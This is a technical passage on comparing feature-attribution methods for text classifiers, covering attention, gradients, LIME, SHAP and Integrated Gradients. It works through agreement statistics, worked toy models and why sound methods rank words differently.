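| IMDb | 179 | 0.06 | 0.37 / 0.37 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.01 | 0.47 / 0.38 |

On 20 Newsgroups, attention and gradients could agree completely about the five most important words and still have a tau near zero, so the statistic could miss the agreement that a reader of a heatmap cares about. On IMDb and the diabetes records, the measured correlations are far too high for the order of the remaining words to be random. If the rest were in random order, attention and gradients would have to rank the top 37 words of an IMDb review identically to reach a tau of 0.37. They must therefore agree on the order of the less important words more than they would by chance.

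The most direct evidence comes from Neely and colleagues, who got similar results with Pearson's $r$ and Kendall's tau. If noise among the small weights were the main reason for attention's weak correlations, switching to $r$, which largely ignores small weights, should have raised them considerably. They don't publish the $r$ values, though, so readers can't tell how much attention gained compared with the other methods. Noise peculiar to attention probably lowers its tau, but on this evidence it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

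### Comparing only the top tokens

Jain and Wallace left open whether attention agrees with the other measures about the most important words. Top-$k$ agreement can test this, but some overlap occurs by chance. If the second method ranks the $n$ tokens randomly, each token in the first method's top $k$ has a $k/n$ chance of being in the second's, so the expected agreement is $k/n$. When $k$ is a quarter of the tokens, unrelated methods have an average agreement of 0.25.

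A simple correction subtracts the chance level and divides by the room left above it:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{agreement} - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

The correction lowers the feature agreement that Krishna and colleagues found between the plain gradient and gradient times input on AG News from 0.61 to 0.48. It matters most in short texts, where even a small $k$ covers much of the sentence.

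The choice of $k$ matters too. Rank-biased overlap avoids choosing a single value by combining the agreement at every depth. With $A_\ell$ for the share of the top $\ell$ tokens that both rankings contain, and $p$ for a number between 0 and 1,

$$\text{RBO} = (1 - p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} p^{\ell-1} A_\ell + p^n$$

A smaller $p$ puts more weight on the first few tokens. For the seven-word review, the measures give these results:

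| Measure | Methods A and B | Average for unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's $r$ | 0.99 | 0 |
| Spearman's correlation | −0.25 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | −0.43 | 0 |
| Top-1 agreement | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Top-3 agreement | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 0.73 | 0.28 |

The methods agree perfectly on the top word, but their agreement on the top three words is below chance because the words ranked second and third have almost no importance.

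The same two explanations can look similar or very different depending on the measure used to compare them. In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) used LIME to explain a model's prediction for a short description of symptoms, before and after replacing "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked". "Heartburn" was the top word both times, while "eat" and "choking" swapped second and fourth places. Across eight measures, the similarity between the two explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90. The lowest value comes from a measure that Burger and colleagues call Kendall's tau, but their formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. A single word inserted near the top can therefore shift every later word and make two similar lists look unrelated. The usual tau would not have this problem.

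Researchers who trace a language model's output to its training documents have had the same problem. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) uses top-n agreement and rank-biased overlap instead of Spearman's correlation, which the bottom ranks dominate. It also checks whether one method's short list is contained in a longer list from the other, which would reveal partial matches that a comparison of equal-length lists misses. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* reports Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau and rank-biased overlap, so readers can see whether a result depends on the measure.

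### A different k for each sentence

A fixed $k$ may suit some sentences and not others. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) use the scores to determine how many tokens to compare. A token counts as important if its score is higher than both neighbours' scores and the sentence average, so a run of adjacent high scores contributes only its peak.

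They tested this on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people have marked the words that justify each label. Annotators marked four words on average, so they set the fixed alternative to $k = 4$. The model was DistilBERT, and the six methods, which did not include attention, were LIME, Partition SHAP, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and versions of the last two multiplied by the input.

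To compare $m$ methods, they first calculate a relevance $r(w)$ for each token, which is the share of methods that select it. They then average the relevance over the tokens that at least one method selects:

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{\sum_w r(w)}{\text{number of tokens with } r(w) > 0}$$

Suppose two methods select four tokens each and have two in common. The two shared tokens have a relevance of 1 and the other four have a relevance of ½, so agreement@k is 4/6, or 0.67. If the methods share no tokens, every selected token has a relevance of ½ and agreement@k is 0.5. This is the lowest possible value for two methods, so a score like 0.6 reflects much less agreement than it seems to.

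The dynamic $k$ helped only a little, mainly with Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Their agreement with other methods was 0 to 0.02 higher than with a fixed $k = 4$. The gains were larger when the fixed $k$ was smaller and disappeared when it was above 5.

Even these gains may be due to chance overlap. The dynamic rule selected an average of 7.3 tokens per sentence for Integrated Gradients, and longer lists overlap more. If two methods select seven and five tokens at random from a 21-token sentence, their expected agreement is about 0.58, compared with 0.55 when both select four. This rise of 0.03 is larger than the improvement from the dynamic $k$.

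### Agreement on phrases

Some disagreements over individual tokens may be too fine to matter. One method may highlight "the" and another "ships" when both point to the phrase "the ships", and a tokeniser may split "unloading" into "un" and "loading". Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, therefore measured agreement on syntactic spans, such as noun phrases and verb phrases. They counted a span as selected if a method selected any token in it. They used the same dataset, model type and attribution methods as in their 2023 study. Inputs averaged 24.4 tokens and 15.3 spans.

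With the dynamic $k$, the average agreement between two methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans. The methods shared about 36% of their selected tokens and 55% of their selected spans. Kamp and colleagues estimated chance agreement as 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans, so the margin over chance appears to grow from 0.07 for tokens to 0.12 for spans.

But those chance levels assume that each method selects four tokens, and the dynamic rule usually selects more. For Integrated Gradients, it nearly doubles the number of selected spans, from 3.7 to 6.9. In a stricter test, Kamp and colleagues shuffled each method's scores within a sentence, applied the dynamic rule to the shuffled scores, and measured agreement with the original. Shuffling keeps the number and distribution of the scores but removes any connection with the words. Averaged over the six methods, agreement with the shuffled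 versions was 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans. The margin over chance is then about 0.03 in both cases, so comparing spans doesn't reveal much agreement that comparing tokens misses.

Agreement varied widely between pairs of methods, which the averages don't show. LIME and Partition SHAP scored 0.82 on spans and 0.78 on tokens, a token score that corresponds to sharing about 72% of their selections. Integrated Gradients agreed less with every other method than with its own shuffled scores.

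Comparing spans can also hide differences that matter. "A dull film" is one noun phrase, so a method that highlights "film" counts as agreeing with one that highlights "dull", although only "dull" expresses an opinion. Kamp and colleagues consider this acceptable for e-SNLI, where a single word rarely decides the label, but caution that other tasks may require distinguishing a noun from its modifier.

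### Positive and negative scores

Attention weights are never negative, but LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP can give a negative score to a token that counts against the predicted class. Before comparing these scores with attention weights, a researcher has to decide whether to treat a token with a large negative score as very important or very unimportant.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) ranks features by absolute value. In its example, four features have scores of 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, and the second is the most important. If the scores kept their signs, that feature would come last. The two rankings agree on the order of only two of the six pairs of features, so the tau between them is −0.33, even though both come from the same scores.

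An attention vector that ranked the four features perfectly by the size of their influence would get the same −0.33 against the signed scores. More generally, suppose that attention orders tokens perfectly by the size of their influence, and that a share $q$ of the tokens have positive scores, regardless of size. In any pair, the signed ranking puts the larger score first only if it is positive, so the average tau is

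$$\tau = 2q - 1$$

If 70% of the scores were positive, tau would average only 0.40, and if 50% were, it would average 0. Agreement among signed methods isn't lowered in this way, because they can all rank the same token last. Using signed scores could therefore make attention look like an outlier even if it correctly measured the size of every token's influence.

The 2019 test avoided this problem by ignoring the signs of both gradients and leave-one-out scores. Neely and colleagues don't say in their main text whether they used absolute values for the other methods. If they ranked signed scores, part of the gap between attention and the other methods in the BiLSTM could come from the signs.

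Taking absolute values also discards the signs of the scores. In a negative review that calls a film "dull but beautiful", both adjectives may have large scores with opposite signs. Taking absolute values puts both words at the top, so the comparison can no longer show whether a method correctly identified which of them supported the verdict. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* first measures how often the signs of two explanations differ, and then computes Kendall's tau on the positive scores only. Attention can't be used in the first step, but someone who reads it as evidence for the predicted class could compare it with the positive scores in the second.

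The signs of the scores also affected the dynamic $k$, because negative scores lower a sentence's average and let more tokens pass the threshold. When Kamp and colleagues calculated the average from positive scores alone, the number of tokens selected for Integrated Gradients fell from 7.3 to 3.5. The number for the plain gradient stayed at 4.6 because its scores are never negative. With this threshold, all six methods agreed with one another better than with shuffled scores.

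### How much disagreement remains

The choice of measure makes a large difference for the BiLSTM. On IMDb, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have a tau of 0.28, which looks like weak agreement, but their $r$ of 0.60 means that a linear function of one method's scores accounts for 36% of the variance in the other's. For DistilBERT, the same two methods have an $r$ of 0.20 to 0.27, or 4% to 7% of the variance, so they disagree substantially even on a measure that is barely affected by the order of unimportant words.

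LIME and Partition SHAP agree closely on DistilBERT. Both score tokens by removing them, so their agreement may reflect this shared approach more than the accuracy of either. But it shows that the measures can detect agreement in a transformer, which makes it harder to dismiss the low values for other pairs as an artefact of measurement.

The answer is less certain for attention, because none of the studies that tested Pearson's $r$ in detail, the dynamic $k$ or syntactic spans included attention. A comparison that included attention and the other methods, used absolute values and reported top-k agreement above chance could still change attention's position relative to the others.

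Using a better coefficient also doesn't change what the methods measure. The plain gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so Sarpong and Commey argue that it would be strange if they agreed.

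## Why do sound methods disagree about the same prediction?

Attribution methods can rank the same words in opposite orders even when every score is exact. Suppose that a film review contains the words "dull", "lifeless" and "slow", and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal 1 if the respective word is present and 0 if it is absent. A model scores how negative the review is:

$$F = 0.9\,\min(1,\; a + b) + 0.1\,c$$

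"Dull" and "lifeless" can each do the other's work, as in the earlier toy model, and "slow" adds a little on its own. With all three words present, the output is 1. The model is simple enough to compute every method without sampling or approximation:

| Method | dull | lifeless | slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients, from zeros | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
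| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Leave-one-out ranks "slow" first and the Shapley value ranks it last. Apart from the tie between "dull" and "lifeless", the two rankings are opposites, with a Kendall's tau of −1.

All four methods give correct results. Leave-one-out measures how the prediction changes when a single word is removed, which is what an editor who can cut only one word needs to know. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients divide the rise from 0 to 1 among the words, and "dull" and "lifeless" together account for 0.9 of it. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early description of DeepLIFT, calls gradient-based results misleading in cases like this. A score of 0 does mislead anyone who takes it to mean that the model didn't use the word, but it correctly describes the effect of a small change.

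### Approximating the model in different places

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives a general account of such differences. It shows that eight common methods all approximate the model $F$ with a linear function $g$ on altered versions of the input $x$.

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\; \ell(F, g, x, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random alteration, $Z$ is the distribution it comes from (the neighbourhood), and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $F$. The coefficients of $g^*$ are the attribution scores. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss:

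| Method | How it alters the input | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Adds small noise | Gradient |
| C-LIME, a LIME for continuous inputs | Adds small noise | Output |
| Gradient times input | Scales the whole input by a factor just below 1 | Gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales the whole input by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
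| LIME | Removes random sets of features, favouring small sets | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Removes random sets, favouring very small and very large ones | Output |
| Leave-one-out | Removes one feature at a time | Change in output |

The review model shows how much the neighbourhood matters. Suppose that a LIME-style method keeps each word with probability $p$ and fits a linear function to the outputs. Adding "dull" raises the output by 0.9 if "lifeless" is missing, which has probability $1 - p$, and otherwise does nothing. The fitted score for "dull" is therefore

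$$0.9\,(1 - p)$$

and the score for "slow" is always 0.1. If the method keeps half of the words on average, "dull" gets 0.45. If it keeps 95% of them, "dull" gets 0.045 and falls below "slow". The order changes at $p = 8/9$, although the model, the sentence and the fitting procedure are the same throughout. As $p$ approaches 1, the scores approach those of leave-one-out, and averaging them over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

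Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve in imitating the model over all possible inputs. However well an explanation imitates the model in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least $d$. To prove this, they take the input on which the explanation does worst and construct a neighbourhood that contains it.

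In the review model, the best linear function is off by 0.225 on at least one combination of words. The gradient scores, with a constant of 0.9, match the model exactly when at most one word is missing, but they are off by 0.9 when "dull" and "lifeless" are both missing. The Shapley scores are exact for the full review and the empty one, but they are off by 0.45 when only one of the two adjectives remains.

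The theorem doesn't imply that any two methods must rank the words differently, or that the bad neighbourhood contains inputs anyone cares about. It also implies nothing about a linear model, where $d$ is 0. Some methods still disagree on linear models because they report different quantities. For $F = 3u + v$ at $u = 1$ and $v = 5$, the plain gradient gives 3 and 1, while gradient times input gives 3 and 5. Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out also include the size of the input in their scores, so they agree with gradient times input.

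Experiments on tables of health and credit data showed the same split. On a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy, the methods that switch features off or scale the input were best at finding unimportant features when the test replaced features with zero. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad were best when the test added noise instead.

Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that would recover the model exactly if the model were as simple as the explanation. This favours the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous inputs, and LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out for features that are either present or absent. They did not test text. The advice is ambiguous there because a word is either present or absent, but its embedding is continuous.

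DeepLIFT does not fit this account, because its scores depend on how a network computes its output as well as on what the output is. The three-word model used earlier to compare Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP shows the effect. Its first term was $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(4x_1 - 2) - x_2)$. For inputs between 0 and 1, this always equals

$$\text{ReLU}(4x_1 - 2 - x_2)$$

DeepLIFT gives words 1 and 2 scores of 2.00 and −1.00 in the original version, but 1.33 and −0.33 in the rewritten one. The rewritten version's scores match those from Integrated Gradients exactly, and word 3, with a score of 1.75, moves from second place to first. Part of the disagreement between DeepLIFT and other methods can therefore come from how someone happened to build the network.

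### What the impossibility theorems prove

Readers of attribution scores often want to know how the model would behave if the input changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods can't guarantee an answer, namely those that are both linear and complete, in the sense described for Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, but the plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

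Two models with a single feature $x$ illustrate the problem. The first is $F(x) = x$. The second rises as $4x$ until $x = 0.5$ and then falls as $3 - 2x$. Both models output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in $x$ from there raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second. The score depends only on the total change in output between the baseline and the input, however the output varies in between.

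Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is possible for any score and any behaviour near the input, provided that the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood and the class of models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Call the lowest success rate over all rising models the specificity, and the lowest success rate over all falling models the sensitivity. Then

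$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than a coin toss.

This is a worst-case result over all models in the class. The scores could still be informative for the networks that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, but used no text datasets. They then checked whether the scores showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no better on images.

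The theorem does not apply to linear models, where the scores identify the behaviour correctly, or to the plain gradient, which always succeeds if the changes are small enough. It assumes features that vary continuously or at least take more than a few values, so it covers the numbers in a word's embedding more directly than the word's presence or absence. Scores for whole words are ambiguous in a similar way. The additive model $0.45a + 0.45b + 0.1c$ has the same Shapley values as the review model, but deleting "dull" lowers the additive model's output by 0.45 and leaves the review model's output unchanged. A reader who knew that the model was additive could work out the effect of any deletion from the scores. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly argues that a reader can learn something definite about a model from a single explanation only if they also know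 that the model is simple or the explanation is stable.

The theorem also doesn't show that methods must disagree, because it doesn't compare them with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement unavoidable. But Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, both covered by the theorem, agree perfectly on the review model. Their agreement would not help a reader find out what happens when "dull" is deleted.

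### Baselines, sampling and broken approximations

Two runs of the same method can disagree because they use different settings or because one of them is inaccurate, even though both are meant to answer the same question.

The baseline is the most influential setting for methods that need one. In the review model, Integrated Gradients gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 when it starts from an empty review. If it starts from a review that already contains "dull", the first term stays at its maximum along the whole path, and the scores become 0, 0 and 0.10, the same as for leave-one-out. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP can use such baselines in practice, because they can draw them from real data, and a real review may well contain a negative word.

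Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to choose a good reference for DeepLIFT, and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* calls the reference the method's only crucial setting apart from the rule for nonlinear steps. The two usual baselines for text are padding tokens and zero embeddings. A padding token's embedding need not be zero, so the two can be different starting points and give different totals to divide among the inputs. On tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with every feature set to its minimum. They add that telling in advance which baseline suits a task requires knowing a good deal about the data and the model.

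Shapley-style methods also need a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent. Suppose a model uses only the first of two features, $F = x_1$, and in the data the second always has the same value as the first, 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both features are 1, the output is ½ above its average, and the method divides that ½ between the features. If absence means replacing a feature with a random value from the data, the first feature receives all of it. If absence means predicting the missing feature from the one that is present, each receives ¼, because the second feature reveals the value of the first. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not independent.

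Estimating Shapley values from a random sample of word orders adds random error. In the review model, "dull" contributes 0.9 if it comes before "lifeless" and 0 if it comes after. With 100 random orders, its estimated score has a standard error of 0.045, and halving the error takes four times as many orders. With only four orders, there is a 1 in 16 chance that "dull" never comes before "lifeless", gets a score of 0 and drops below "slow". These errors matter most for words whose true scores are close together.

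LIME has a related problem in that it can overfit when there are few samples, and Han and colleagues note that its implementations apparently don't check the fitted function on held-out samples. Neely and colleagues used 1,000 samples for inputs of up to 240 tokens, or about four per token for the longest reviews. If too few samples were the main cause of disagreement, LIME should agree less with other methods on IMDb's long reviews than on the short sentences of SST-2. In DistilBERT it did agree less with Integrated Gradients on IMDb, but in the BiLSTM it agreed more, so sampling error can't explain the overall pattern.

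Fast approximations can also fail on some architectures. Sarpong and Commey describe Deep-SHAP as exact for networks made of linear and ReLU layers with one fixed baseline, and as a heuristic for anything more complex. But it is not always exact even for those simpler networks, because the three-word model above is one of them and its Deep-SHAP scores differ from the exact Shapley values.

DeepLIFT is even harder to apply to DistilBERT because its Rescale rule handles functions of a single number, whereas attention multiplies weights by vectors, and both change with the input. If a weight goes from 0.2 to 0.8 and a value from 1 to 3, their product rises by 2.2. An implementation that uses the ordinary gradient at this step would assign 1.8 to the weight and 1.6 to the value, or 3.4 in total. Neely and colleagues don't report a test for this kind of failure. A simple test would check whether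 DeepLIFT's scores add up to the change in output.

### Preferences for certain kinds of words

Attribution methods also differ in the kinds of words they rank highly. In their 2024 study of syntactic spans, Kamp and colleagues counted the kinds of words in each method's top four tokens on e-SNLI's sentence pairs. Punctuation made up roughly 10% of these tokens for three gradient-based methods (Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients times input). The plain gradient, LIME and Partition SHAP did not favour punctuation in this way, and neither did the human annotators.

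The same division appeared for stop words (very common words such as "the") and for parts of speech. Across the kinds of words, 25 of the 36 tests comparing the three methods with the other three and the annotators showed a statistically significant difference. No comparison within either group did. Integrated Gradients times input was the least typical of its group and accounts for 6 of the 11 between-group tests without a significant difference.

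Two studies can also use the same name for different quantities. The standard formula for Integrated Gradients already multiplies by the input's difference from the baseline. Presumably, then, the version that Kamp and colleagues call "times input" is the standard one, and the version they call Integrated Gradients leaves out the multiplication.

Noun phrases show how methods' different preferences lead them to disagree. Kamp and colleagues selected phrases that the plain gradient, gradient times input, LIME and Partition SHAP had all highlighted, and examined the 1,963 that consisted of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". The plain gradient chose the noun in 1,951 of them, and gradient times input chose the determiner in 899 (46%) of those.

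Kamp and colleagues suggest that some methods find roughly where the important information is in the sentence, but not the exact word. They think the preference for punctuation comes from the methods, since nearly every example contains two full stops and these can't help the model tell the labels apart. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it. A transformer may also use a full stop's position to collect information from the rest of the sentence, in which case a high score for the full stop would not be an error.

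The sign of the scores might also contribute to the difference over nouns. The plain gradient's scores are never negative, while gradient times input can give a noun a large negative score and so drop it from the top four. Kamp and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Punctuation alone explains little of the disagreement. Ten per cent of four tokens is only 0.4 tokens per sentence, while two methods differed, on average, on well over half of the tokens they selected.

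### Why DistilBERT and sentence pairs might be harder

Unrelated methods agreed far less for DistilBERT than for the BiLSTM. For the BiLSTM, they also agreed less on sentence pairs than on single texts. Neely and colleagues measured both differences but did not test what caused them, so the explanations below are conjectures.

The most natural explanation is that DistilBERT may be further from additive than the BiLSTM sentiment classifiers, which extends the earlier point about Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. In a nearly additive model the choice of neighbourhood hardly matters, so even methods that measure different things give similar rankings. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conjecture that attribution worked better on tables than on images in their experiments because the models for tables were simpler.

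Sentence pairs may require more interaction between words. Suppose a model predicts that two sentences contradict each other because one contains "asleep" ($a$) and the other "running" ($b$), with some help from a third word ($c$):

$$F = 0.6\,ab + 0.4\,c$$

Deleting either "asleep" or "running" lowers the score by 0.6, so leave-one-out ranks both above the third word. Shapley values rank the third word first, because the other two get only 0.3 each. It is unclear which of those two should rank higher, since neither means much without the other. Neely and colleagues make this point and suggest that several rankings may be equally faithful.

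The design of the two models fits this explanation. For sentence pairs, the BiLSTM processes each text separately, then passes on the two vectors together with their absolute difference and their product. These extra steps, which the single-text version doesn't have, make the output less additive. DistilBERT reads a pair as one sequence with a marker between the texts, so it processes both kinds of task the same way, and agreement between attribution methods was about equally low on both.

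A faulty approximation in DeepLIFT could also lower agreement on DistilBERT, but it can't fully explain the disagreement. LIME and Integrated Gradients don't use DeepLIFT's rules, and they still agreed less in DistilBERT than in the BiLSTM on every dataset. Hidden states that mix information from many words are another possible cause. Text length is an unlikely cause, because in the BiLSTM the methods agreed best on single texts, including IMDb's long reviews.

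LIME can test the first conjecture because it already fits a linear function of word presence to each model. If DistilBERT is less additive than the BiLSTM, the linear function should predict DistilBERT's output less accurately than the BiLSTM's on held-out samples, and the methods should disagree most on the sentences where the fit is worst.

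## Should attention weights be expected to match gradients or removal effects?

Attention weights can rank words differently from gradients and removal effects even in a model simple enough to calculate everything exactly. Take an encoder that processes each word separately, so that the hidden state $h_t$ contains nothing about the other words, and let

$$c_t = \theta \cdot h_t, \qquad z = \sum_t \alpha_t c_t$$

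Here $z$ is the logit, the number that $\sigma$ turns into a probability. The content of word $t$, $c_t$, is the logit the model would produce if all its attention were on that word. The logit is therefore an average of the words' contents, weighted by attention.

Deleting word $t$ leaves the other words' contents unchanged and rescales their weights to sum to 1. Writing $z_{-t}$ for the logit without the word, the leave-one-out effect is

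$$z - z_{-t} = \frac{\alpha_t\,(c_t - z)}{1 - \alpha_t} = \alpha_t\,(c_t - z_{-t})$$

If the encoder is linear and the attention weights stay fixed, input times gradient is $\alpha_t c_t$, the attention weight times the word's content. Deleting the word changes the output by the attention weight times the difference between the word's content and the model's output on the remaining text.

Suppose that a model scores how positive a review is, and the review contains "warm", "superb" and "dull", with a logit of 1.1:

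| Word | Attention | Content | Input times gradient | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| superb | 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| dull | 0.10 | −4 | −0.40 | −0.57 |

"Warm" gets most of the attention, but deleting it has the smallest effect. The other two words alone give a logit of 1.25, close to the content of "warm", so the review is about as positive without it. If signs are ignored, attention has a Kendall's tau of −0.33 with leave-one-out and 0.33 with input times gradient. If signs are kept, input times gradient and leave-one-out rank the words identically, and attention has a tau of 0.33 with both. Attention then looks like the outlier, although all three columns are correct.

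The plain gradient gives yet another result. In a linear encoder with fixed attention, the gradient for each word has length $\alpha_t$ times a constant that is the same for every word. It therefore ranks the words exactly as attention does, with "warm" first, but only because the attention weight is a factor in the gradient's length.

### From separate words to a BiLSTM

Attention weights match the size of $\alpha_t c_t$ well when the weights vary much more than the contents. If weights and contents are unrelated and equally spread on a logarithmic scale, Kendall's tau between the weights and the size of the product averages 0.5. The averaging encoder in the 2019 test is close to this model, so the shared factor $\alpha_t$ alone could produce much of the high correlation between its attention weights and gradients.

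A BiLSTM adds an effect that does not depend on the deleted word's own attention weight. Deleting word $t$ changes the other hidden states, and with them the other words' weights and contents, to $\alpha'_k$ and $c'_k$. The effect on the logit becomes

$$z - z_{-t} = \frac{\alpha_t\,(c_t - z)}{1 - \alpha_t} + \sum_{k \neq t}\left(\frac{\alpha_k}{1 - \alpha_t}\,c_k - \alpha'_k c'_k\right)$$

The sum can be large even when $\alpha_t$ is zero. Suppose a BiLSTM reads "not good" and puts all its attention on the position of "good". The content there is −3 because the hidden state also reflects "not". Without "not", it would be +3. Deleting "not" therefore changes the logit by 6, even though "not" has an attention weight of 0.

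The simpler formula still holds exactly for removing a hidden state instead of a word. This fits Meister and colleagues' finding that attention in a BiLSTM correlates much better with the importance of hidden states than with that of words.

### Gradients and LIME for a layer of attention

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derive gradient and LIME explanations for a small transformer-like classifier. It has a single layer with several attention heads, followed by a linear output, and it has no residual connections or further nonlinear steps. For one head, with $s_t$ as the attention score before the softmax, their result for the gradient amounts to

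$$\nabla_{e_t} z = \alpha_t\,\big[\,\nabla_{e_t} c_t + (c_t - z)\,\nabla_{e_t} s_t\,\big]$$

The first term is the effect of changing the word's content while its weight stays fixed. Jain and Wallace measured only this term. The second term is the effect of moving attention towards the word. It contains the same difference $c_t - z$ as the deletion formula, because moving attention to a word with average content changes nothing.

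LIME's coefficients take a different form. In the version that Lopardo and colleagues analyse, LIME replaces a removed word with an unknown-word marker instead of deleting it. For one head, the coefficient is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,\big(\alpha_t c_t - \tilde{\alpha}_t \tilde{c}_t\big)$$

where $\tilde{\alpha}_t$ and $\tilde{c}_t$ are the attention weight and content of the marker in the same position. The average $z$ does not appear, because the derivation neglects the small change in the other words' weights. Deletion compares a word with the rest of the text, while replacement compares it with the marker. If the marker's content is zero, LIME's scores are proportional to input times gradient.

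The LIME result assumes a long text with no repeated words, padded to fill an even longer input window. For a 99-token negative review with some repeated words, the predicted coefficients were close to those from five runs of the standard LIME software.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more useful insights than attention weights alone. Their strongest reason is that the output layer can cancel a word's influence. If $c_t = 0$, the word adds nothing to the weighted sum however much attention it gets. Averaging attention over heads can also hide cancellation. If two heads each give a word a weight of 0.5, but its content is 2 in one and −2 in the other, its contributions cancel while its average attention stays at 0.5. The formulas show that attention lacks information that the other scores contain, but not which of those scores best describes the model, since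 deletion and replacement measure different changes.

For deeper models, Lopardo and colleagues report only one example, a negative review classified by a model with six layers and six heads trained on IMDb. LIME and the average attention in the first layer had a Pearson's $r$ of −0.42, or 0.67 after taking absolute values. The change is consistent with the fact that attention weights have no sign, but one review isn't enough to tell how often attention and LIME agree.

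Some explanation methods add the missing factor by multiplying attention by a gradient. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* describes Grad-SAM, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight, after replacing negative gradients with zero. In the three-word model that gradient is $c_t$, so the scores are 0.60, 0.90 and 0, which removes "dull" from the explanation. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) instead uses either the full gradient or its absolute value. For the three-word model, the full gradient gives the same scores as input times gradient.

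### Does training bring attention and content together?

Attention could still be a good guide if training gave the most attention to the words with the strongest content. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for a model of the same form as the one above. The proof assumes that every text contains exactly one word that occurs with only one label, such as "superb" in positive reviews, and that all its other words occur equally often with both labels.

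In the first stage of their proof, a single large training step makes each word's content roughly proportional to how much more often it occurs with one label than the other. In the second, they fix the word embeddings and train only the vector for [CLS], which determines the attention weights. If that vector settles into a stable direction, the indicative word gets the highest attention in every text, though irrelevant words can tie with it unless the data meet a further condition.

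In such a model, attention and content pick out the same word. The proof doesn't cover real reviews, which usually contain several informative words, sometimes supporting opposite labels. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a two-layer attention model trained on IMDb and Yelp reviews, where words more strongly associated with one label tended to have higher attention scores. This makes some correlation between attention and importance likely, but gives no reason to expect the full rankings to match.

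### Removal effects in large language models

Researchers who compress the memory of large language models use the same deletion formula. For each head, a model stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token. The keys help determine the attention weights, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values. To save memory, a system can delete some of these entries. In *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) derive the formula for one head's output, with the token's value vector replacing the word's content and the head's output replacing $z$. They conclude that attention alone is not enough, because a token matters only if its value also differs from the current output. *CAOTE* (2025) gives an example in which including the value vectors changes which token has the smallest effect.

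*PeekKV* (2026) proves that the formula is exact for one head at one step, since the remaining keys and values do not change. Deleting a stored entry is therefore like removing a hidden state from a BiLSTM. It differs from omitting the word from the prompt, because other tokens' stored vectors can still contain information from that word.

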